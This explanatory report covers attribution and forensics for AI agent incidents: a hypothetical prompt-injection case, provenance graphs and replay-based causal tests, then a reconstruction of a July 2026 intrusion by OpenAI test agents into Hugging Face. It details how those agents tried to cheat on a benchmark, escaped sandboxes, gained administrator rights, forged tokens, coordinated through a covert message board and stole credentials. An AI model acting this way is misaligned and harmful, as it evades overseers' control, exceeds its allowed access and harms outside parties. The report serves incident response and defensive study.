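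In the log entries after 15:01:53, a search for session T-5371 finds nothing, and a search for instance 17 finds only ordinary tickets. The investigator has to search for the key instead of the agent. A search for K2 returns 64 reads from one outside address between 19:46:52 and 20:24:10, each of a different customer. Of those customers, 52 were not among the original 300 and would have been missed by a notice based on the session alone, so the supplier has to notify 352 people. K2 created no further keys, so the search for new credentials ends there.

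The second record, the tool server's log, has the same 302 calls for session T-5371 and none for K2. This confirms that the evening's calls did not come through any of the supplier's agents.

The ticket came from customer 3058's account, but somebody may have broken into it, and only the support portal's login records could help show whether that happened. Nobody knows who was at 203.0.113.77, whether that person also wrote the ticket, or where the data went afterwards. The supplier should record these as open questions instead of choosing the most likely answers.

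Each finding should also cite the record that supports it, especially if a language model helped with the analysis. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) audits AI-generated findings about agent logs by checking whether the records supplied for the analysis support them. The audit tests whether the cited text appears at the cited location, but not whether it influenced the agent, which requires different evidence.

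### Four explanations for the same call

An agent's credential may appear beside a harmful call because somebody stole it, because the agent followed injected instructions, or because the agent overstepped without an attacker. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, call this last case "harmful misoperation" and give the example of an agent that turns a vague request into a deletion the user never wanted. The explanation may also be innocent, if somebody with the authority to order the action did so. For example, a manager might ask an agent to read 300 customer records because a part is faulty.

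| Record | Stolen credential | Injected instructions | Agent's own overstepping | Legitimate order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime's entry for the call | Missing | Present | Present | Present |
| Source address | Usually unfamiliar | The agent's own | The agent's own | The agent's own |
| Request for the action in the prompt | No prompt exists | In a ticket, web page, memory file or tool reply | None, or only a vaguer goal | In the principal's instructions |
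| Approval of these arguments | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none | Present if policy requires one |
| Rerun without the request | Not possible | Action usually stops | Nothing to remove | Action usually stops |

By these tests, the afternoon calls in the supplier's case came from injected instructions, and the evening calls came from a stolen credential. One incident can easily include both, so the investigator should apply the table to each group of calls rather than to the whole incident.

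The table can mislead if an intruder controls the runtime's machine. The calls then come from the usual address, and the intruder can write matching entries in the runtime's log. The model provider's copy of the conversation is the best check, because none of the model's replies in it would include those calls.

An injected instruction is also hard to tell from a legitimate order when both arrive through the same channel. If Priya's assistant takes orders by email, a forged email from her address looks like an order from her. The investigator needs a record of how the system authenticated the sender, not just the text of the message. Li, Li and Li warn that attacker-controlled content can distort the logs themselves. For example, a ticket might include the line "approved by the sales manager", which a careless reader of the log could mistake for an actual approval.

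### Provenance graphs and false links

The investigator could read every entry in a session of 302 calls. For larger cases, software can trace the links in a provenance graph, which connects events and data to show what influenced what. Sardianos and colleagues date this kind of reconstruction from audit data to BackTracker, a 2003 tool that recorded how processes (running programs) and files on one computer affected each other.

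The method starts from something suspicious and reads the log backward. Whenever an entry shows that an object influenced one already in the graph, the software adds the influencing object. It ignores any influence that came too late to matter. Suppose the investigator asks what led to the creation of K2 at 14:38:26. The software adds session T-5371, which made the request, and then everything that entered the session before then, including the ticket and the order lookup. It leaves out the memory note because the session wrote it 23 minutes later.

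The links show only what could have influenced what, and in a long-running program nearly everything could have. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged an attack in which a user opened a link in a phishing email and the browser downloaded a malicious program. The user had visited only 11 websites in 29 minutes, but the graph linked the browser to 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source of the file. The connection closest in time to the download was to Google, so timing did not identify the source. This excess of false links is called dependency explosion.

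Their solution, BEEP, divides a program's run into units and records when data passes from one unit to another. Most long-running programs consist of a loop that handles one input after another, and each pass through the loop is a unit. All 94 long-running programs they examined had this structure. In the phishing case, BEEP cut the graph from 354 links to 23, leaving one email and one malicious website. Across three case studies the graphs shrank about 41-fold on average, and programs ran less than 1.4% slower.

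A session number serves the same purpose for an agent. Instance 17 answers about ten tickets an hour, so it read about 60 in the six hours before the theft. Dividing the graph by session links K2 to one ticket, plus whatever came in through memory files, rather than to all 60, as would happen if the graph treated the instance as one object.

Inside a session the problem returns in a worse form. The runtime sends the model the whole message list at every step, so each earlier item in the list could have influenced each later call. For the 302 calls in session T-5371, that makes

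```
302 × 301 / 2  =  45,451
```

possible links from one call's result to a later call, before counting the ticket and the standing instructions. BEEP's approach doesn't help here, because the model really does read all of this text each time. The operating system can't help either, since it has no record of which sentence in the list the model responded to.

Sardianos and colleagues suggest dividing the message list by source, with the ticket as one piece and each tool reply as another. When a piece arrives, a recorder outside the agent gives it a label that nobody can change afterwards. Software then discards unlikely links, first by comparing the wording of each piece with the action, and then, if the investigator has access to the model's internals, by measuring which pieces the model drew on. For the creation of K2, comparing the wording would pick out the ticket, which mentions a key,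 over the roughly 170 customer records the agent had already read. Sardianos and colleagues regard both methods as ways to decide what to test. Usable evidence of a link comes only from removing a piece and rerunning the agent.

The graph stores the agent's own explanation of its reasoning as an object with no causal links, so an investigator can read the explanation but can't use it to connect a ticket to an action.

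### Graphs built for agents

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM with two layers. One layer holds the things an agent has before it starts, such as its model, tools, standing instructions and long-term memory. The other holds the outside input, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results of a run. Links between the layers record, for example, that an action wrote to a memory file or that a later context read from it. Further links connect agents that send each other messages or delegate work.

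An investigator queries the graph to find a suspicious point, trace back and then forward from it, and compare the path with a written rule. The rule for memory poisoning, for instance, requires that the saved text came from an untrusted source and that a later action used it. At the supplier, the note about customer 3058 meets only the first condition, because instance 23 read it without acting on it.

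Researchers tested Agent-BOM on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files, email and other tools. In one of four staged attacks, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to memory, then retrieved it in a later session and deleted the folder. A query starting from the deletion traced it back through the memory file to the original input.

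This demonstration of tracing across sessions is useful, but it doesn't show how often the method finds the wrong path. Agent-BOM also assumes that nobody can tamper with the logging, and its graph is incomplete if the agent's software doesn't record memory use or how it assembled each prompt.

*AgentTracer* (Yao and Wu, 2026) does report error rates. Its software starts from a suspicious tool call and works back to the injected text, looking for the point where the agent's actions drifted from the user's task. It found the right injection point in 94% of cases and reconstructed the path with 94% precision. At the supplier, the software would have to compare the agent's actions with the supplier's own rules instead, as AlignmentCheck would, because the malicious text is part of the customer's request.

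### From sequence to cause

The ticket came before the reads and contained a request for them, but neither fact proves that it caused them. Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the decisive step works poorly. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a best result of about 14% on Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs in which the responsible agent and step are known. Later tests on the same collection reached about 26%.

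Shah's software reruns the agent instead. It keeps every step before a chosen one unchanged, has the model generate that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. Because the model's output varies, the software repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's reply, edit the message list, or switch to another model from that step on.

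When the model makes the choice at one step again, it also makes all the later choices again, so an irrelevant early step can seem important merely because it comes before the real decision. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance, since the agent is committed after that point.

Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. In one of Shah's tests, an artificial three-step run fails only if both of the first two steps go wrong. The published total implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. The effects, measured as the fall in the failure rate from 100%, are then:

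```
choose step 1 again       1 − 0.3            =  0.70
choose step 2 again       1 − 0.3            =  0.70
choose both again         1 − 0.3 × 0.3      =  0.91
Shapley value of each     (0.70 + 0.21) / 2  =  0.455
```

The two steps' separate effects add up to 1.40, more than their combined effect of 0.91. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, corrects this by averaging what each step contributes when it comes first (0.70) and when it comes second (0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21), which gives 0.455 for each. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, very close to the correct values.

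For the supplier's theft, comparing reruns with and without the hidden passage is a better test than making the model choose again at a single step, which would probably reveal nothing. If the passage works nearly every time, the agent will steal the records again whichever step the investigator repeats, so no step will seem to matter. Suppose the investigator does 20 reruns of each kind, and the agent reads other customers' records in 19 of the runs with the passage and in none of the runs without it. The difference is 95 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 99, which is strong evidence that the passage caused the reads.

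The reruns must not use the real order system, or they would repeat the theft. The investigator can give the agent recorded replies as long as it makes the same calls as before. Once it makes a different call, the investigator needs a test copy of the database, preferably as it stood on 28 July.

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a related method that replaces one step with a corrected version and reruns the rest. A step counts as responsible if any of its proposed corrections makes the run succeed. This is useful for repairs, but a step where someone could have stopped the harm may not be the one that started it. For example, a check on outgoing replies would also have protected the supplier.

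### When a replay can be trusted

Shah validated the software on two artificial cases with known answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Shah reports no measurement of how often replays match the original run. They found the same omission in the other replay methods they reviewed.

Their own experiment shows why such a rate matters. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tool calls sometimes failed at random, and compared runs restored from each state with the original run. Five runs restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. This happened because the saved states left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that as well,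 every restored run matched the original.

An investigator who only compared the copies with each other would have concluded that the replay was perfect. The supplier should therefore compare its reruns with the original session before editing anything. The experiment used no language model, and the final result of the task never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that such errors would alter a conclusion about a real agent.

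Hosted models are a bigger obstacle because, as Shah explains, their replies can vary even at settings meant to make them repeatable, partly because the provider processes many customers' requests together. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model, none of 4 replies matched the original, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls is a very small sample, but the supplier should expect the same problem.

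The comparison of two sets of 20 runs needs only the same model and the same range of behaviour, not exact repetition. If the provider changes the model without notice, investigators can't meet even these conditions. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues advise them to make no causal claim, since a confidence interval from a different model would be meaningless.

### HANSARD's grades of evidence

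HANSARD assigns each finding one of four grades, which limit what an investigator may conclude from it.

| Grade | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the log | Ideas to investigate |
| E1 | A sealed log from one recorder, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | A description of what the log recorded, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with a stated margin of error | A claim about cause |
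| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent recorders under separate control | A claim that names a responsible party |

If the order API's log has sequence numbers and hash chains, with digests held outside the company, the finding that session T-5371 created K2 reaches E1. The finding that the hidden passage caused the reads depends on the replay, and reaches E2 only if the supplier can still use the same model. To name customer 3058 as the attacker, the supplier would need E3, which its own logs can't provide.

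The highest grade a finding can reach depends on what the operator set up before the incident. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0, and E3 requires standing arrangements with other organisations. Sardianos and colleagues expect most investigations to end at E1 and consider it dangerous to name a culprit at that grade.

The grades seem right for a court or a regulator but too strict for the first hours of a response. The supplier should revoke K2 on E0 evidence, because a mistaken revocation does little harm and a delay could do a lot. It should have stronger evidence before accusing a customer.

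### Harm that several agents do together

Removing one agent from a replay may change nothing if another would have done the same thing. Sardianos and colleagues worry that agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act among several interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. They call this "attribution laundering" and propose a number, the residual, to detect it.

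Let *v* of an agent or group be the fall in the probability of harm when the investigator removes it from the replay. The residual is

```
residual = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents)
```

Suppose the supplier has two agents that both read the malicious ticket, and either will send K2 to the outsider if the other has not. Removing just one agent would not prevent the harm, but removing both would. If instead one agent creates K2 and the other sends it, removing either prevents the harm.

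```
two redundant agents     (1 − (0 + 0)) / 1  =   1
one agent acting alone   (1 − (1 + 0)) / 1  =   0
two agents in series     (1 − (1 + 1)) / 1  =  −1
```

A residual near 1 means the group caused the harm even though no single agent was essential to it. A residual of 0 or less means the harm depended on individual agents. With three agents in series, the residual falls to −2.

A residual of 1 doesn't rule out the agent that sent the key as a cause. To test this, the investigator holds the other agent to what it actually did, which was nothing, and then removes the sender. K2 then never leaves, so the sender was a cause. The report should also state how many other agents the investigator had to hold fixed, which in this case is one.

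Sardianos and colleagues have not calibrated the residual on real cases, and they warn that ordinary backup arrangements produce the same pattern as laundering. At the supplier, for example, if instance 17 had been offline, the ticket would have gone to one of the other 49 instances, which run the same program and would probably have followed the same instructions. The residual for the 50 instances would therefore be close to 1, even though nobody had tried to hide anything. For the supplier, it would mainly be a sign that replacing instance 17 won't fix the problem.

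### Missing identifiers and missing logs

Sometimes the only evidence left is text that agents wrote, such as a report pasted into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. A reader won't notice, but an auditor who holds the keys can measure how well each stretch of text fits each agent and find where the best match changes. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent.

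They also tested whether the recovered names help identify the agent responsible for a failure. They removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, or scrambled the boundaries between messages, and then had a language model name the responsible agent. The results below are ranges because they tested three ways of reading the transcript.

| Transcript | Right agent, ordinary text | Right agent, text with keyed signals |
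|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |
| Message boundaries scrambled | 25–34% | 35–37% |

With names removed, the method recovers about half of what it could from an intact transcript. It is still wrong more than three times out of four, partly because the language model often picks the wrong agent even when the transcript is complete. Such a result would be E0 on HANSARD's scale.

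The agents' operators must install the keys beforehand and control how the model picks each word, which a company that rents its model may not be able to do. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and nobody tried to forge or remove it in the tests. The method also wouldn't help reconstruct the supplier's evening, because the outsider's 64 calls contain no text that an agent wrote.

Logs from the machines themselves may survive with some entries missing. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model searches such logs for entries that are related in meaning, such as two commands containing the same file path, when the entry that linked them is missing. This can suggest where related activity continues after a gap. At the supplier, an investigator without the session numbers could find most of the 300 reads by searching for the customer numbers in the reply to customer 3058.

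No method of recovery can replace a field that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the log cannot show whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. The supplier's rule lets an agent read only the record of the customer it is serving. If no log recorded which customer that was, even 302 perfectly preserved entries would not show that instance 17 had broken the rule.

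## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was reconstructed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody had hijacked them. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but the two companies needed another week to find out whose agents they were. Working out which agents had done what took until late August, because many of the records did not identify an agent.

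### The incident

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. According to METR, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on it on 7 July. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Each agent ran once, on one task, so instance and session were the same thing here.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

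The agents installed software from Artifactory, an internal package server. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for it by design. From May, agents used this credential to leave notes for each other on the server. The credential already allowed them to write files there, so they didn't have to break in. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn the shared credential into an administrator token, then created two administrator accounts.

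Heavy use by the agents brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads, so the credential was gone before the attack on Hugging Face began. But agents could still use parts of the new server anonymously. On 8 July they reached the internet through it and set up a new message board, where each message was the name of a directory. METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the main board and about 700 that joined the attack.

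On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials and then run the agents' commands. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but did not say whose it was. It did not yet know which model the system used.

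OpenAI had earlier warnings about its own agents but didn't connect them with Hugging Face until 20 July.

| Date | Company | What it learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI | A team saw an agent use the message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI | Responders traced a network scan to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and let the run continue |
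| 5 July | OpenAI | Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in on the package server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | It cut off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert at 12:03 UTC led to ExploitGym, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
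| 20 July | Both | They connected the two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI | It disclosed its role publicly |

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual calls by the package server's identities, not Hugging Face, because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

### The match on 20 July

The agents had used an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to keep payloads and stolen credentials. OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face's systems among the files preserved from this account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail in OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August.

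The replaced credentials alone were evidence, but not proof, that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution, and two unrelated thieves can hold the same leaked credential. OpenAI writes only that the replaced credentials made a shared incident "possible".

Hugging Face then reported two more matches in its evidence, the hostname of OpenAI's internal package server and the same Organization 1 account. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to leave that hostname behind, so the three matches together are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

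None of this evidence named an agent. The same credentials appeared in both companies' records and linked them, much as K2 linked the supplier's afternoon and evening records. If the credentials are long and random, companies in this position could compare hashes of them instead of exchanging the credentials themselves.

The two companies might have made the link sooner. They were already in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. If Hugging Face had found the hostname by then and mentioned it, OpenAI could perhaps have stopped its agents before they took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. This is a guess, because OpenAI's account does not include the date Hugging Face found the hostname.

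### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct a timeline from a log of the intruder's actions, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

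The full technical timeline, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. The replay that Hugging Face published with it contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts:

| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
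| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, so more than a quarter of these actions happened before that and can't have come from Hugging Face's production logs. The records of those earlier actions presumably came from a Modal cloud customer's sandbox, which the agents had taken over on 9 July and used as a base.

Hugging Face later corrected its description of how long the intrusion lasted. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the recovered campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half. An investigator who confused the two periods could search the wrong logs or overestimate how long customers' data was exposed.

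The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, because most of them failed. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that "every destructive cloud API call" the agent made used the option `DryRun=True`, which tells the cloud service to simulate a call without carrying it out. In a log that recorded the name of each call but not its arguments, these simulations would have looked like real attempts to destroy things.

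Even a complete log at Hugging Face could not have shown which agent was responsible for each command. The agents used a public Hugging Face dataset to control the machines they had taken over. A script on each machine fetched a command file from the dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the results. The machine's log could record that the script ran a command, but not which of about 700 agents had written it. Other agents took part without touching those machines. OpenAI describes one run that read stolen results another agent had already uploaded to the dataset.

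### OpenAI's reconstruction

OpenAI could reconstruct the intrusion from the agents' side, using the package server's records, the files from the Organization 1 account and its own agents' transcripts, which include their reasoning and tool calls. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate the main findings. The resulting report gives times, to the minute, for key events between April and July.

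This evidence let OpenAI follow individual agents across company boundaries. For instance, OpenAI could establish that a GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. At Hugging Face, the same reads would appear under a production server's credential.

OpenAI also had to clean up while it was investigating. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Accounts don't match agents one-to-one, because several agents can share an account and one agent can create several.

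### METR and Redwood's evidence

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked at its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimates that the researchers used about $400,000 in free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

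The copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to split each file across hundreds or thousands of directory names. After grouping the fragments, METR had roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus some entries it could not classify.

The transcripts were harder to collect. On the first two visits the team had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To check how complete this set was, OpenAI sampled about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and looked in the set for the agents that wrote them. It found only a quarter of those agents. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more simply for transcripts containing both the board's location on the server and "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This returned 1,196 transcripts,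 some of which the team already had.

The first search missed most of the relevant activity because it looked for suspicious content rather than for everyone who had used the board. If the server had logged a run identifier for each entry, one query would have listed the runs involved.

### Matching messages to agents

Agents on the board chose their own names, often based on their task. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and the bug's number. A second agent with the same task took a similar name, which METR prints as PHASEONE[big] because part of it is redacted. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project, and only learned on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

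These were only declared names, so any agent could use another's. Early on 13 July an agent admitted on the board that it had posted as another agent by mistake and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began to post public keys beside their names and sign later messages, so readers could check that the same key holder had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages.

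The signatures could link messages to each other but not to a particular run at OpenAI, because nothing proved who had posted the key. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

METR therefore used the transcripts to identify the writers. If a transcript contains the tool call that created a directory with the message's exact name, that agent wrote the message, whatever name appears in the text. METR randomly sampled 100 messages and had a language model search every transcript for the matching calls. The model found the exact call for 93. For another six it found a likely writer or a script that an agent had left running, and for one it found nothing.

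METR concludes from this that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share slightly below 95%. The sample does support METR's view that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout.

Knowing who wrote a message doesn't establish who was responsible for what followed. PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. No system recorded these handoffs as delegations, so investigators had to infer them from messages and the agents' reasoning.

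### Reconstructing the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. METR looked for points in the transcripts where the actual time appeared, such as in the output of a `date` command or a web server's reply. It then spread the other steps evenly between those points.

If an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 200 and 14:06 at step 260, the method would place step 230 at 14:03. But if the first of those 60 steps had taken four minutes and the rest had been quick, the true time would be about 14:05.

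METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were all within a few minutes. But known times tend to occur close together, so the large test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy in long stretches without any.

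Errors of a few minutes don't matter for the overall story. METR places the first successful command on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI's table has 16:07. Such small errors can matter when working out which agent did something first. METR's estimates date one test in the message board's timeline to before the board existed, and METR assumes the time or the order of the transcript is wrong.

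### What was missing

METR estimates that its data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Some transcripts ended too early. Others lost their latest part when containers reset during a run, which also erased the latest part of the agent's memory. One agent remarked on messages under its name that it did not remember sending.

Agents also exchanged messages away from the main board, either elsewhere on the package server or sometimes through outside services or Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the communication on the package server, and METR thinks the outside channels carried only a small share of the total.

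The records may also have been altered. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems the board ran on. METR found no sign that anyone had changed the messages, but it had no transcripts from that last week to check. Some transcripts also contained falsified tool calls.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, to read the transcripts. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also could not rule out that the model had described the agents in the transcripts too favorably. The counts that METR tested by sampling are therefore more reliable than its descriptions of what individual agents were trying to do.

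The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it received no payment and that, apart from redactions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

### A fourth reconstruction from public links

In September a group of outsiders found further evidence on the open internet. Agents had stored pieces of code in a link-shortening service, with each short link holding one piece and the address of the next. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how the group followed these chains and reassembled over 80,000 payloads.

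The group connected the links to the incident by their content. One chain contained a script that scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation. It knew that the agents had used link shorteners but had not known of this list, which had been public for more than two months and included Hugging Face API keys that the company had revoked in July.

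### Differences between the accounts

OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates it to about 23:00. They may both be right, because METR writes that PHASEONE10841 discovered it could create directories about seven hours before it used one to ask for help, so at around 16:00. The entry OpenAI counts as the first message was therefore probably a test. The two entries look alike on the server, and investigators need the transcript to tell that the agent meant the later one for other agents to read.

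The timelines differ more on the outside sandbox. In Hugging Face's timeline, as Dubach reports it, agents ran a command there with full control at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed case of such access in the Modal customer's sandbox, probably the same one, is at 11:34. The access could have begun before OpenAI's first confirmed case, so the earlier record is the better guide if its clock was right.

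OpenAI and METR also describe the motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the test online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject a solution obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. METR's version explains more of the behaviour, since the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers before they attacked Hugging Face.

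### What per-agent identity would have changed

Nobody can rerun the incident with better logs, so the judgements here are inferences from the published accounts.

A separate identity for each run would have made the agents' use of the package server much easier to trace. OpenAI writes that its controls were meant to address "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions", among other risks, but the shared credential made attribution harder. If every server entry had included a run identifier, investigators would not have needed to search transcripts to find out which agent wrote a message, or rely on names that agents had made up. The server's clock would also have recorded when each message was written.

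The rebuilt server would also have had to refuse anonymous requests. Removing the shared credential in July closed one route to administrator access but did not identify the agents that could still get in without a credential.

Identifying each agent would also have let OpenAI stop individual runs. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. OpenAI could have ended those 53 runs, deleted the board and left the other agents working. Instead, it had to block the whole evaluation on 20 July. But by the afternoon of 11 July, hundreds of agents were taking part and more were joining quickly, so stopping them one at a time would probably have been too slow. OpenAI is now building tools to halt runs by workload, agent type or evaluation task, which is less precise than stopping individual runs but would suit an attack of that size.

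Individual credentials would have helped much less with the forged administrator tokens. On 26 June an agent used the shared credential to obtain a genuine token, then combined it with a forged one to get administrator rights. Individual credentials would have shown which agent obtained the genuine token, but after that the log would have recorded an administrator or an invented account such as "karchive7dee-admin". On 13 July agents stole the key with which the server signed its tokens, and from then on they could have put any agent's name in a token. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material in the server's cache and made themselves a new administrator token.

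A separate identity service would have prevented this forgery by keeping the signing key off the package server, which would have needed only a public key to check tokens. But the agents could already run commands inside the server, so they might have found a way around the check.

Naming OpenAI's agents would not have changed what Hugging Face saw when they used stolen tokens. Those tokens identified their rightful owners, so a log that relied on them would have wrongly attributed the agents' actions to 14 users whose tokens had leaked. The source address could also be misleading, because agents sent some requests through the outside sandbox or a public screenshot service. Requiring proof of possession would have been more effective against copied tokens.

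The missed warnings are the weakest part of the case for better agent identity. More precise names in the log would have helped OpenAI's responders find which runs to stop, but they had not decided that any run needed stopping. On 27 June they already knew which evaluation was behind the network scan and that its agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found the unauthorised account, but those in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and testing resumed two days later.

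OpenAI has since changed both that decision and its logging. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it with hindsight. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.
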